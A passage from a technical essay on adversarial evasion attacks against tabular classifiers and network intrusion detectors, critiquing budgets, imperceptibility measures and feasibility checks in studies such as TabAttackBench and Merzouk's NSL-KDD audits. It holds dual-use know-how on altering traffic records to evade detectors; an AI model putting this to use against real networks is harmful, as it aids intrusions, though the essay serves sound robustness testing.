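| mask | call that generates the records | every feature can move | 0 holds a feature fixed; the mask can have the same shape as the data |
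| y | call that generates the records | the model's own predictions | the true labels |

Clipping is easy to miss in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. According to its documentation, the clipping limits are set on the classifier and default to none, so a tester who checks only the attack's settings will run the attack without clipping. The pair (0, 1) is enough for min-max scaled data, but z-scored data needs arrays that give each feature its own minimum and maximum.

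The wrapper can also scale the input by subtracting one set of values and dividing by another. The tester then passes in raw records, and both the limits and eps are in raw units. This makes the limits easier to read, but eps has to be an array of step sizes because no single value suits all the raw columns.

In the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, FGSM uses the model's predictions as labels by default. According to the documentation, using the true labels can cause "label leaking", where the alteration itself reveals the correct label. This is mainly a problem when training on altered records. In an evasion test, the default matters for attack records that the detector already classifies as normal. FGSM moves these records away from "normal" and may push them back to "attack", which can raise the detection rate. Starting only from records that the detector classifies correctly avoids this,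 because their predicted and true labels are the same.

The attack has no setting for whole numbers or one-hot groups, so the tester has to write step 6 separately. This also affects the "minimal" option, which increases the step size, by default 0.1 at a time, until it finds the smallest that works. On the seven-column record with limits of 0 and 1, it would fail at 0.1 and succeed at 0.2, with a score of −0.34. After restoration that record scores 0.46 again, so the reported minimum belongs to a record that can't exist.

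These gaps may affect published results. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) used the toolbox to attack intrusion detectors with 12 to 123 input features, including one-hot columns for the destination's region and the application protocol. From 30 features upwards, the attacks succeeded more often as the number of features grew. They suggest this is because the attacker can spread small changes over more unimportant features. That fits the linear arithmetic, but they describe the attacks only by naming the library and the three methods, and don't mention limits, a mask or rounding. If they didn't restore the one-hot columns to valid values, part of the rise could come from fractional regions and protocols. Repeating the test with step 6 would show how much of the rise this accounts for.

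Settings with the same name can also mean different things in different libraries. MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.gradient_method* defines eps in its gradient attack as a proportion of the data range, sets the default limits to 0 and 1, and uses the Euclidean norm by default. If a tester moves z-scored records to this library from one that wasn't clipping them, and doesn't change the settings, every below-average value will be raised to the mean.

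### Searching over whole category changes

Gradient attacks tend not to change categorical features. He and colleagues saw this even on Adult, a set of census records in which 99 of the 105 encoded columns are categorical. Most of the attacks they compared concentrated on the six numerical columns. PGD was the exception, which they attribute to its projection step. PGD's random start is another possible reason, because it moves every column before the attack uses a gradient.

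To find weaknesses like the one in the login column, a tester has to switch features fully from one value to another. This is easy in NSL-KDD because its protocols, services and flags form only 2,310 combinations, and a tester can classify all of them for one record in a single batch. Each yes-or-no feature added to the search doubles that number. If the mask rules out changes to protocol, service and flag, fewer combinations remain.

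Other security data has far more categories. One intrusion-prevention data set contains 242,467 attack reports, each a sequence of 20 log entries with 1,103 possible values per entry. In each report, there are about 22,000 ways to change one entry and about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ ways to change five. *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs* (Bao, Han and colleagues, 2022) presents FEAT, a method for such cases that uses gradients to narrow the search and then tests whole changes.

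FEAT represents each possible category with an indicator that is 1 if the record has that category and 0 otherwise. It temporarily treats these indicators as continuous, computes the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to them, and keeps the L features with the largest gradients. It then changes each of those features to another category and records a reward, which is higher when the classifier assigns more probability to a wrong class.

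From there, FEAT treats the features like slot machines with unknown payouts, a standard problem known as the multi-armed bandit. In each round it changes the feature with the highest value of

B = μ + √(α · v · ln t / k) + ln t / k

Here μ is the feature's average reward so far, v is the variance of its rewards, k is the number of times FEAT has tried it, and t is the number of rounds. The last two terms favour features that FEAT has rarely tried, and α sets the weight of the variance. After a few rounds, FEAT computes a new gradient from the altered record and ranks the features again. The maximum number of changed features replaces ε as the budget, and FEAT stops when it reaches that maximum or the time limit.

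When allowed to change five of the 20 entries, a quarter of the report, FEAT fooled the classifier on 92% of the intrusion-prevention reports and took 0.28 seconds per report. A greedy search without gradients reached 80% in 136 seconds, and a greedy search over features ranked by gradient reached 77% in about 2 seconds. This classifier rates a report as common, intermediate or urgent, so a success means a wrong threat level and not necessarily a missed attack. The bandit method needs the rewards to stay stable between rankings. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof of this and rely on experiments instead.

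In a linear detector, the gradient predicts the effect of a whole change exactly, as with the login change, but in a deep network the slope at 0 describes only the start of a jump to 1, so the prediction can be wrong. Xu, He and colleagues (2022) measured this error's effect on the same intrusion-prevention data in *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training*. With one change allowed, choosing the entry by its gradient and then trying all its values succeeded on 41.5% of reports, while trying every value of every entry succeeded on 66.1%. The two attacks differ only in how they choose the entry, so the 25-point gap comes from choosing the wrong entry by gradient. The gradient method was faster, taking about 2 seconds compared with 35 for the full search. FEAT reduces the risk of a wrong choice by testing several highly ranked features before selecting one.

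Xu and colleagues propose an attack that needs no rounding, because every record it produces has whole categories. It gives each feature a probability for every category, uses gradients to adjust those probabilities towards a higher loss, and then draws complete records from them. With five changes allowed, it succeeded on 96.6% of reports, compared with 82.4% for the gradient-guided greedy search, but took about three times as long.

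These methods assume that all features are categorical, but connection records also contain counts and rates. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) describes hybrids that run a gradient attack first and search only where it fails. Simonetto (2024) built one of these hybrids, in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, for data with relations between features. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (2023) uses a search that needs no gradients, so it also works on decision trees and forests. The search picks one feature at a time, tries every category or a grid of numerical values, and keeps changes that lower the model's score.

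For a differentiable detector on NSL-KDD, a tester can combine categorical and numerical changes more simply by setting the permitted categories first, then running FGSM on the numerical features with the categories masked. The tester must compute the gradient on the record with its new categories, because changing the service can reverse the direction a byte count should move.

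## Setting the budget when no one looks at a picture

For images, a budget counts as small if a person can't tell the altered picture from the original. This test shows that the alteration would escape notice and that the right answer hasn't changed, because a digit that still looks like a 3 is still a 3. Comparing two records by eye supports neither conclusion.

Someone who compares an altered record with the original can spot any change, even one from 491 bytes to 492, but someone who sees only the altered record often can't tell that it was changed. In an example from He and colleagues, an attack on a loan applicant's record in the German Credit data set lengthens the loan from 24 to 31.3 months, raises the amount from 2,384 to 4,606 marks and lowers the applicant's age from 64 to 58.6. The model then predicts a default. They call these changes minor yet realistic. A clerk who could check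 the age against the applicant's passport might disagree, but one with no other documents would question only the fractions.

Human eyesight matters even less for intrusion records, because detectors classify connections in bulk and few people read them. A changed record should keep the label "attack" as long as the attack still works, and the size of the change doesn't determine whether it does.

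### Four substitutes for the eye

TabAttackBench, the benchmark by He and colleagues, measures what they call imperceptibility in four ways, and lower is better for each. Let x be the original record, x' the altered one and n the number of columns after encoding.

Proximity is the ordinary straight-line distance:

D = √( Σ (x'ⱼ − xⱼ)² )

A step of ε on each of n columns has Euclidean length ε√n, the longest change the budget allows. For the 122 columns of one-hot encoded NSL-KDD and ε = 0.1, the limit is 1.10. Switching the protocol from TCP to UDP changes two columns by 1 each, which has length √2, or 1.41. By this measure, one protocol switch is a bigger change than moving every column by a tenth of its range, which includes changing the source byte count by 138 million.

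He and colleagues suggest trying Gower's distance, which was designed for mixed data. It averages a score between 0 and 1 for each original feature. For a numerical feature, the score is the change divided by the feature's range. For a categorical feature, it is 1 if the category changes and 0 otherwise. The protocol switch then has a distance of 1/41, or 0.024, while moving the other 38 features by 0.1 has a distance of 0.093. The two distances therefore rank these changes in opposite orders.

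Sparsity is the share of columns that changed:

S = (number of columns where x'ⱼ ≠ xⱼ) / n

FGSM scores badly on the number of columns changed because it is designed to change every column that has a non-zero slope and room to move. The count ignores the size of each change, so adding one byte counts as much as adding a billion.

Deviation asks whether the altered record still fits the data as a whole. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how features vary together:

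M = √( (x' − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x' − μ) )

Here μ is the average record and Σ is the covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. A record counts as an outlier if M² exceeds a critical value of the chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom. The critical value is set so that only a chosen share of normally distributed records, such as 5%, exceed it.

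If two features have a correlation of 0.9, a record one standard deviation above average on both has a squared Mahalanobis distance (M²) of about 1.05. A record one standard deviation above average on the first and one below on the second has an M² of 20, far over the 5% threshold of 5.99. Both records are the same straight-line distance from the average.

FGSM ignores such correlations, and its small changes add up even without them. If 28 features are independent and the attack shifts each by k standard deviations, in directions unrelated to the record's original values, the average M² rises from 28 to 28(1 + k²). The 5% threshold is about 41, so a shift of 0.7 standard deviations on every feature is enough to push the average M² over it.

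Sensitivity, introduced earlier, adds up the numerical changes in standard deviations σⱼ:

SEN = Σ |x'ⱼ − xⱼ| / σⱼ

A small change therefore counts heavily in a feature that hardly ever varies.

### What TabAttackBench found

The benchmark uses eleven min-max scaled data sets from fields such as finance, physics and healthcare, but none from network security. Three have both numerical and categorical features. Each attack was tested on logistic regression, a small feed-forward network (multilayer perceptron, or MLP) and two transformers built for tabular data.

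Besides FGSM, BIM and PGD, the study includes two attacks that look for the smallest change that works. DeepFool treats the classifier's decision boundary as flat, steps to the nearest point on it, and repeats until the label changes. The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) minimises

‖δ‖ + c · g(x + δ)

where δ is the alteration and g measures how far the true class still leads the best wrong class. The constant c sets how much a misclassification is worth in added distance. Random Gaussian noise serves as the control.

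To pick a budget for comparing the attacks, He and colleagues found the ε at which each success curve levelled off and took the most common value, which was 0.3 for FGSM, BIM and PGD. This procedure chooses the budget based on attack success, so it can't show that the budget is small.

FGSM did nearly as well as PGD on numerical data. In the full results at ε = 0.3, their success rates were within five percentage points for 23 of the 32 combinations of numerical data set and model. PGD was ahead in seven of the other nine. The largest gap was on phoneme, a data set of speech sounds, where PGD fooled one of the transformers on 80% of records and FGSM on 56%.

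Some of that near-equality may come from PGD's settings. It started at a random point and took ten steps of ε/10, so no feature could move more than ε from its starting point. A feature that starts at −ε/2 and should end at +ε reaches only +ε/2. If the starting points are spread evenly, features with room to move end up at three quarters of ε on average. On logistic regression, where FGSM is exact, PGD never beat FGSM, and on phoneme it reached only 54% compared with FGSM's 66%. Giving PGD more or longer steps would make the comparison fairer.

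BIM's step size also caused a problem. The attack's success rate against one transformer on MiniBooNE, a set of physics measurements, fell from 100% to about 40% as ε grew. The drop disappeared when He and colleagues cut the step size from 0.2 to 0.05 and doubled the number of steps to 20. The worst case can't become milder as the budget grows, so a success curve that falls as ε increases indicates a fault in the attack.

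On the eight numerical data sets, FGSM changed 82% to 100% of the columns. The table below gives success and outlier rates on Adult, the census records described earlier, and COMPAS, which contains criminal-justice records. Each range covers the four models. The first row gives the models' error rates on unaltered records, because the benchmark's success rate appears to include records the model already got wrong.

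| Attack | Adult: success | Adult: outliers | COMPAS: success | COMPAS: outliers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 17–20% | not listed | 29–33% | not listed |
| noise, ε = 1 | 20–22% | 20–23% | 34–48% | 77–79% |
| C&W | 20–31% | 14–16% | 35–51% | 6–9% |
| DeepFool | 41–98% | 20–57% | 99–100% | 24–51% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 30–100% | 73–100% | 84–100% | 100% |
| PGD, ε = 0.3 | 29–100% | 39–100% | 77–100% | 99–100% |

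C&W has by far the lowest outlier rates, but it hardly works on Adult and COMPAS. It added between 3 and 10 percentage points to the models' ordinary error on Adult and between 2 and 19 on COMPAS. This may be partly because He and colleagues allowed only ten optimisation steps for each value of c. On Electricity, another mixed data set, C&W succeeded on at least 98% of records and its outlier rates were 2% to 10%, so an attack can stay close to the data and still have a high success rate.

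DeepFool's results on COMPAS also count against a fixed trade-off, because it succeeded almost every time and produced at most half as many outliers as FGSM. But the comparison favours DeepFool, which stops as soon as the label changes, while FGSM uses its whole budget on every record. On Higgs, a particle-physics dataset, FGSM's success levelled off at ε = 0.07, so a test at 0.3 mostly measures how conspicuous the extra perturbation is. A fairer test would find the smallest successful ε for each record before measuring anything else.

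### Do the measures work?

According to the study's discussion, FGSM, BIM and PGD turned nearly all Adult records into outliers on every model. The full results at ε = 0.3 match this for three of the models, but on the MLP, 73% of records became outliers under FGSM and 39% under PGD. The discussion also gives an average distance of 4.42 for PGD on Adult. This distance must come from a larger budget, because with 105 columns the limit ε√n is 3.07 at ε = 0.3. The discussion probably uses the best budget for each model, which was 1 for the MLP.

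An outlier rate also has to be compared with the rate for clean records. On logistic regression, C&W left the records of two data sets unchanged to four decimal places, and its reported success rate exactly equalled the model's ordinary error rate. The outlier rates were still 7% and 16%, so these must be the rates for the clean records. The Adult results suggest a clean rate of about 16% there too, in which case C&W created hardly any outliers. The published formula measures each record's distance from its original position, so an unmoved record could never be an outlier. The code seems to measure distance from the average record instead.

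The count of changed columns needs a tolerance. In the full results, C&W changed 99.8% of Adult's columns even on the MLP, where the average distance was zero to four decimal places. In the discussion, C&W's share is 0 to 2% for the mixed data sets. Rounding error would explain the gap, because a value that comes back as 0.0000001 instead of 0 counts as changed. The natural tolerance is the smallest real change in raw units, such as one byte.

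The listed sensitivities don't fit their own definition either. On Higgs, FGSM moved records an average distance of 1.29 against logistic regression. No feature moved by more than 0.3, so the changes in a record must add up to at least 1.29²/0.3, or about 5.5, on average. A min-max scaled feature has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, which puts the sensitivity at 11 or more, but the study lists 0.18. The study must have used some other normalisation, so readers can't take these figures as numbers of standard deviations.

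He and colleagues combine the four measures into one score with a harmonic mean, which can hide the deficiencies the score was meant to reveal. Lower values are better on these measures, and a harmonic mean is pulled toward its smallest terms. Values of 0.01, 1, 1 and 1 give a score of 0.04, so an attack that fails on three measures looks excellent. On Adult's MLP, FGSM produced almost twice as many outliers as PGD but still got the better score because it changed fewer columns. Using the worst of the four measures as the score would reveal a deficiency in any one of them.

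### Mahalanobis distance and one-hot columns

In a valid record, the columns of each one-hot group add up to 1. Because that total never varies, the covariance matrix Σ is singular and Σ⁻¹ doesn't exist. Adult has eight such groups, so at most 97 of its 105 columns are independent. The formula can't be applied as written, and the result depends on the workaround used in the code.

Consider the altered protocol (0.9, 0.1, −0.1) from earlier, whose columns add up to 0.9.

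- A pseudo-inverse ignores every direction in which the data never vary. The broken total then costs nothing.
- Adding a small constant λ to each variance makes the matrix invertible, but makes the broken total very expensive. With λ at one millionth, it adds about 0.1²/(3λ), or 3,300, to M². The 5% threshold for 105 columns is about 130.
- Dropping one column per group also works, but the answer then depends on which one. Without the ICMP column, the record looks like 90% TCP and 10% UDP. Without the TCP column, it looks like a full TCP connection with a bit of UDP added and a bit of ICMP taken away.

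The same record can therefore be unremarkable or an extreme outlier. Restoring whole categories before measuring removes this ambiguity. The degrees of freedom should then equal the number of independent columns.

Rare categories remain a problem even in valid records. A category that appears in a share p of the records contributes 1/p − 1 to the M² of any record that has it, and the other features can only add to that. With a threshold of 130, any record with a category rarer than about one in 131 is therefore an outlier. This may be why so many clean Adult records fail the test. NSL-KDD has 70 services, so ordinary connections to rarely used ones could fail for the same reason.

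### Why PGD changes half of the category columns

Against the three neural networks, PGD changed about half of the one-hot columns, while FGSM and BIM changed almost none. The published figures suggest that PGD's random start caused the difference, rather than the projection step that He and colleagues credit, but the study didn't test this.

The study defines BIM and PGD with the same update and projection, so they differ only in where they start. A random start moves each column up or down with equal probability. Clipping then undoes half of these moves for columns at 0 or 1, which include all one-hot columns. Electricity has seven numerical and seven one-hot columns, so a random start should change about 10.5 of the 14, or 75%. On the MLP, PGD changed 74.9% and plain noise changed 74.7%. On Adult's MLP, PGD changed 51.8% and plain noise changed 52.3%.

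FGSM probably didn't move the category columns because their slopes were zero, which would happen if the networks looked up each category in a table that passes no gradient back. Larger slopes on the numerical features wouldn't explain it, since FGSM ignores slope size, and clipping would cancel only about half of the moves. Logistic regression has no such table, and FGSM changed 42.9% of Adult's columns when attacking it. PGD changed exactly the same share, as it should when the gradient overrides the random start.

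If this is right, the benchmark shows very little about how the neural networks respond to changed categories. A tester can check whether it is right by printing the gradient for the category columns before running the attack.

### Weighting features by how closely people watch them

All four measures leave out who might be looking. Ballet, Renard and colleagues tried to include this in 2019 with LowProFool, a version of DeepFool for tables. As He and colleagues describe it, the attack changes the label while minimising a weighted distance:

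‖(x' − x) ⊙ v‖²

The symbol ⊙ means that each feature's change is multiplied by its own weight vⱼ. The weight, which stands in for the feature's importance, is the absolute value of the feature's Pearson correlation coefficient, a measure of linear association. The idea is that an expert checks the important features and overlooks the rest. The method drops categorical features.

For a linear model and the Euclidean norm, the best alteration moves each feature in proportion to wⱼ/vⱼ², where wⱼ is the feature's weight in the model and vⱼ is its correlation. If two features have the same model weight but correlations of 0.6 and 0.1, the second moves 36 times as far. A feature with a correlation of zero can move any distance without using any of the budget.

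Using linear correlation to estimate how much attention analysts give a feature is hard to defend for intrusion records. A few enormous transfers can leave source bytes with a weak linear correlation, even if analysts look at that column first. A tester with access to analysts could ask them for the weights instead. By contrast, the Feature Importance Guided Attack, which the same review describes, changes the most influential features so that it can alter as few as possible.

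### Budgets in attacker cost

A different approach asks what a change would cost the person making it. In its simplest form, each feature has a price cⱼ per unit of change, and the total has to stay within a budget B:

Σ cⱼ · |x'ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ B

The penalty for changing a feature can depend on the direction of the change, which a distance doesn't allow. An attacker may easily add bytes to a connection, but removing them breaks it, so the penalty for a decrease would be infinite.

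Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso developed budgets of this kind in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022). One example of the limit, from He and colleagues, is the financial cost of a fraud. The utility in the title is what the attacker stands to gain, and an evasion that costs more than it earns is a poor reason to call a model weak. For intrusion detection, Teuffenbach and colleagues designed an attack in 2020 that accounts for how hard each feature is to change.

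A cost budget also calls for a different attack. Near x, each unit of budget spent on feature j raises the loss by |gⱼ|/cⱼ, where gⱼ is the slope. The best attack spends the whole budget on the feature with the highest ratio until that feature reaches its limit, then moves on to the next. FGSM spreads its changes over all features, so no choice of ε turns it into a cost-limited attack. The nearest equivalent is to give each feature its own cap εⱼ, with larger caps for features that are easy to change and zero for those that can't be changed. The sign step remains exact for a linear model under these caps.

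The drawback is that someone has to set the prices. Two laboratories with the same data and scaler will compute the same distance, but they will reach different conclusions about the same detector if they price a failed login differently.

### Is imperceptibility the right goal?

He and colleagues still aim for imperceptible changes, but adapt the idea to tabular data. They argue that conspicuous changes could damage the data's integrity or trip a quality check. That makes sense for a loan application or a medical record, which a person may compare with other documents. A small change also makes it more plausible that the true label still holds.

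The opposing view is that in security only cost, function and automated checks matter. The defender doesn't have the original attack record to compare with the altered one, so keeping the two close gives the attacker no protection. The true label can also be tested directly by checking whether the attack still works. If it does, the record is still an attack, however far its features have moved.

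*TabularBench*, another benchmark, focuses on the model. It compares the robustness of over 200 tabular models in finance, healthcare and security against the Constrained Adaptive Attack, the hybrid of gradient and search methods mentioned earlier.

For intrusion detection, the second view is more convincing. A small ε can exclude a large change that the attacker can make with no effort, like the one to the login flag in the seven-column example, and can permit a small change that the attacker can't make. A fixed ε therefore doesn't describe what an attacker can do, but it is still useful for comparing two detectors that share a scaler, because both face the same test.

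The outlier rate is worth keeping, but as a stand-in for a second automated check behind the detector. A tester should use the check that the network actually runs, at a threshold its operators can tolerate. A check that flags 16% of clean records, as the Mahalanobis rule seems to do on Adult, would give operators too many false alarms.

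## Checking whether the altered record could exist

The outlier rate measures how unusual an altered record is, but that doesn't determine whether the record could exist. A loan applicant can type an impossible value into a form, though the lender's software may reject it. But software computes intrusion records from the packets it observes, so the detector will never have to classify a record that no traffic can produce. A test that counts a mistake on such a record as an evasion overstates the danger. *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024), a survey of these attacks, distinguishes this data from images by the constraints on its features and the dependencies between them.

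A tester can put seven questions to each altered record, roughly from the easiest to the hardest.

1. Type: are counts whole numbers, and are yes-or-no features 0 or 1?
2. Category: does each one-hot group contain exactly one 1?
3. Range: does every value lie between its feature's limits?
4. Derived values: do totals, averages and rates agree with the features they come from?
5. Control: could the attacker change every feature that moved?
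6. Label: is the connection still an attack?
7. Traffic: could real packets produce this record?

A short program can answer the first three from a description of the columns. The fourth requires the formulas behind the features and the fifth requires a stated attacker, neither of which is in the table.

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* systematically reviews 53 papers that introduce or apply such attacks. It groups questions 1 to 5 under "feasibility" and lists label preservation and plausibility (whether an expert would find the record coherent) separately.

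### What the first three checks catch

Merzouk, Cuppens and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Analysis of Adversarial Examples in Intrusion Detection*, ran the first three checks on altered NSL-KDD records. They trained a network with two hidden layers to separate attacks from normal traffic, then altered the attack records in the test set. They min-max scaled the features, set ε to 0.1, and didn't clip the results.

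Every FGSM record failed all three checks. One had a same-service rate of 1.1 and a login flag of −0.1. It also had a value of 0.1 in the column for Telnet, a remote-login service, while another service was active.

The 100% figures follow almost entirely from the settings. A yes-or-no column can't move by 0.1 and still be 0 or 1. Without clipping, a column at 0 goes out of range whenever the step is negative. The 84 one-hot columns each start at one end of their range, so at least one will almost certainly go out of range. Clipping would have reduced the out-of-range share to zero, and restoring the types would have done the same for the other two shares. The audit shows that raw FGSM output can't be used as evidence of evasion, but not how many evasions would still work after these repairs.

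The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) computes how strongly each feature influences each class, changes the most influential feature, and repeats until the label changes. In the audit, it moved features by 0.1 at a time and changed about two per record, never more than four. Of the altered records, 67.29% had non-binary values in yes-or-no columns, 67.27% had several categories active at once, and only 0.01% had a value out of range.

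The first two shares are nearly equal because raising an unused service column from 0 to 0.1 breaks both rules. Changing the login flag would break only the first, so almost all the type failures must have involved categories. The tiny out-of-range share is less reassuring than it looks, because JSMA favoured features with very large maximums, such as source bytes. A range check accepts a step of 0.1 in that feature, even though it is a tenth of the largest transfer in the data.

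*A Landscape of Adversarial Threats to Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection* (Merzouk, 2024) extends the 2022 audit with two newer data sets, UNSW-NB15 and CIDDS-001, both recorded in virtual networks. In every data set, every record altered by FGSM again failed all three checks. The table gives the NSL-KDD results for all seven attacks, including three variants of C&W. One variant tries to minimise the Euclidean length of the alteration, another its largest single change, and the third the number of features changed.

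| Attack | Columns changed (mean) | Largest change (mean) | Out of range | Non-binary | Several categories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 121.0 | 0.10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BIM | 120.9 | 0.10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepFool | 121.0 | 0.05 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| C&W, length | 13.9 | 0.47 | 99.38% | 100% | 0% |
| C&W, largest change | 17.0 | 0.06 | 73.70% | 75.46% | 28.26% |
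| C&W, number changed | 3.7 | 0.85 | 70.27% | 58.01% | 0.24% |
| JSMA | 2.3 | 0.18 | 0.01% | 31.93% | 31.02% |

The 0% for the length-minimising C&W attack reflects a gap in the audit's category rule, which flags only records with more than one active category. C&W tends to change the column for the record's own category. If it changes TCP from (1, 0, 0) to (0.4, 0, 0), the record still has only one active category and passes, although a protocol column can only be 0 or 1. The non-binary check catches that case, but (0, 0, 0) would pass both checks despite having no protocol. The second question in the list therefore requires exactly one 1.

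The share of JSMA records with several categories fell from 67% in the 2020 audit to 31% in the extended audit. For the version of the C&W attack that minimises the largest change to any feature, the share rose from under 1% to 28%. Both audits used NSL-KDD and the same kind of network, so the cause is probably retraining or a changed attack setting. Retraining can change which features are most influential, and those are the features JSMA alters. A validity share for such an attack therefore describes one trained model, and a tester who wants to generalise should train several.

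The range check also depends on where the limits come from. The audit used the smallest and largest values in the test set. Its out-of-range records include a connection lasting −22 seconds, a transfer of −200 megabytes, and a packet with a time-to-live of 474. The time-to-live field has 8 bits, so it can't hold more than 255. Where a feature's definition sets a limit like this, that limit is better than the observed maximum. An observed maximum can rule out a longer connection that is possible, and in a heavy-tailed column it allows almost any value.

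The audit's network had ordinary weights on its one-hot columns, and FGSM changed practically all of them. In TabAttackBench, FGSM left the category columns of neural networks almost untouched. This difference supports the suspicion that TabAttackBench's networks used lookup tables that pass no gradient back, although the two studies also differ in their data, code and clipping. A tester who finds no category failures should therefore check the gradients on those columns before concluding that the attack produces valid records.

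### Why the detection rates add up to 100

In the 2020 audit, FGSM lowered the detection rate from 75.11% to 24.88%. The two figures add up to 99.99%, and the extended version has the same pattern.

| Model | Before | After FGSM | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NSL-KDD, 2020 | 75.11% | 24.88% | 99.99% |
| NSL-KDD, 2022 | 74.20% | 25.80% | 100.00% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 88.01% | 11.99% | 100.00% |
| CIDDS-001 | 99.52% | 0.47% | 99.99% |

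BIM and JSMA gave rates within 0.01 points of FGSM's on every model. Merzouk calls the JSMA result surprising, because JSMA works in a fundamentally different way, and knows of no clear explanation for it.

A likely explanation is that all three attacks flipped nearly every prediction, in both directions. The audit used the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which by default uses the detector's own predictions as labels, so FGSM pushes attack records that the detector had already missed back towards "attack". If every prediction flips, the new detection rate equals the old miss rate. With true labels, FGSM would have pushed the missed records further into "normal", and they would most likely have stayed missed.

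The same explanation fits JSMA, which needs a target class. If the tester doesn't name one, the toolbox picks a wrong class at random. With two classes there is only one wrong class, and if "wrong" means different from the model's prediction, JSMA also flips every prediction.

This is an inference from the totals, but coincidence is unlikely because four models and three attacks all match. The 2020 description is ambiguous because it takes the loss with respect to the "original class", which could mean the true label or the model's first answer. Checking whether the audit's public code passes labels to the attack would help settle the question.

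If the inference is right, the published rates understate the attacks' effect on the records that matter, which are those the network originally caught. Of every 10,000 attack records, the 2020 network caught 7,511 and missed 2,489. After FGSM, it would have missed all 7,511 and caught almost all of the others, so its detection rate would have been about 25% across all attack records but about zero on those it had originally caught. None of those evasions counts as valid, since every FGSM record failed the first three checks.

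It would also change how to read a comparison in the extended version, where FGSM, BIM and JSMA succeeded on exactly the same UNSW-NB15 records, while DeepFool's successes overlapped with theirs by only 90%. Merzouk suggests that DeepFool succeeded where the others failed. But if the others failed only on records that the detector had missed from the start, DeepFool's extra successes are attacks that the detector was already missing.

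### Values computed from other values

A record can pass the first three checks and still have feature values that are inconsistent with each other. For example, a hypothetical detector uses three features of a flow, which is a summary of the packets exchanged in one connection. In its training data, the byte count ranges from 0 to 100,000, the packet count from 0 to 200, and the mean packet size from 0 to 1,500 bytes. With min-max scaling and ε = 0.05, FGSM can change these by 5,000 bytes, 10 packets and 75 bytes per packet. Suppose it raises the byte count and mean packet size but lowers the packet count.

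| Feature | Original | After the step | With the mean recomputed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| bytes | 12,000 | 17,000 | 17,000 |
| packets | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| mean packet size | 600 | 675 | 1,700 |

No flow could produce the altered record, even though its values are whole numbers within their ranges and each change is within the budget. The record lists 17,000 bytes in 10 packets, which is a mean of 1,700 bytes per packet, but it lists the mean as 675.

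Recomputing the mean removes the contradiction but creates two other problems. Most networks limit a packet to 1,500 bytes, so a mean of 1,700 isn't possible on those networks. The mean has also moved by 1,100 bytes, or 73% of its range, which is nearly 15 times the budget. A tester who recomputes derived values has to repeat the range and budget checks afterwards.

The other ways to make the three numbers agree undo part of the attack. Keeping 10 packets and a mean of 675 requires 6,750 bytes, which is fewer than the original flow had, although the gradient indicated an increase. Keeping 17,000 bytes and a mean of 675 requires about 25 packets, although the gradient indicated fewer than 20. The repaired record may be further from evading the detector than the original was, so the tester has to classify it again.

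NSL-KDD has similar relations between its counts and rates. The file-transfer record used earlier has two recent connections to the same host, so its connection-opening error rate can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. An upward step of 0.1 produces a rate of 0.1, which would require 0.2 failed connections. FGSM can also raise the count from 2 to 53 in the same step. At the data set's two-decimal precision, five errors in 53 connections give a rate of 0.09 and six give 0.11, so 0.10 is still impossible, and clipping and rounding would not fix either case.

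Categories can also conflict with each other. Merzouk gives the example of SSH, a service for secure remote login, combined with the protocol UDP. It is hard to list every rule about which values can occur together, and he proposes starting from a correlation matrix, which shows how closely each pair of numerical features varies together. In UNSW-NB15, the features that count earlier connections are strongly correlated.

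Correlation helps a tester find pairs of features to investigate, but it isn't enough to decide which records to reject. Even when two features have a correlation of 0.9, some real records can depart from the pattern. Mean packet size is an exact function of two other features, yet it could have a weak linear correlation with both. If the software that computes the features is available, its source code gives the exact formulas. Otherwise a tester can mine the rules from real records.

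Any rule should first be tested on unaltered records. The 1,500-byte limit, for instance, can fail on traffic captured inside a server, where the network hardware may merge several packets before the software receives them. If many unaltered records break a rule, the rule is wrong for that data set, but if only a few do, those records may contain errors, as with the NSL-KDD rows that listed ICMP as a service.

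### Features outside the attacker's control

FGSM assumes that the attacker can set every unmasked feature separately. In the extended audit, it changed almost every UNSW-NB15 feature in every record, and Merzouk doubts that an attacker could ever have that much control over network traffic.

The sender of a connection chooses how many bytes to send, but the number returned depends on the machine at the other end. The sender can influence that number by requesting something else, although this may change the purpose of the connection. Counts and rates over neighbouring connections depend partly on other people's traffic. A mask that marks each feature as either "fixed" or "free" can't represent this partial control, but a separate limit for each feature can.

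All seven attacks in the extended audit relied on only one feature in common, and it was of this last kind. It counts how many of the last 100 connections had the same source and destination as the current one. Every attack changed it in more than half of its UNSW-NB15 records, and JSMA did so in 88%. An attacker can't change that number by editing a single connection. Lowering it would mean connecting less often or spreading the connections among more machines, and either would also change the records of the other connections.

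Some features depend on other records, so checking a single record cannot show whether their values are consistent with the rest of the set. Suppose that ten connections from the same attack reach a host within two seconds, so their counts run from 1 to 10. FGSM might lower the last count from 10 to 7. A connection with a count of 7 could exist by itself, but not in a test set that still contains the nine connections before it. A tester can avoid this by masking features that depend on other records, or by recomputing them for the whole set after the attack.

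Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, call for specifying in advance what the attacker controls. They identify five elements of a detection system that an attacker might exploit, and describe the attacker's "power" as the knowledge of and influence over each one. Without this description, the fifth check has no right answer, because a feature that an outsider cannot change may be easy to change for someone who already controls a machine inside the network.

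### Is it still an attack?

If the alteration has removed the attack, "normal" is the correct answer and the detector has made no mistake.

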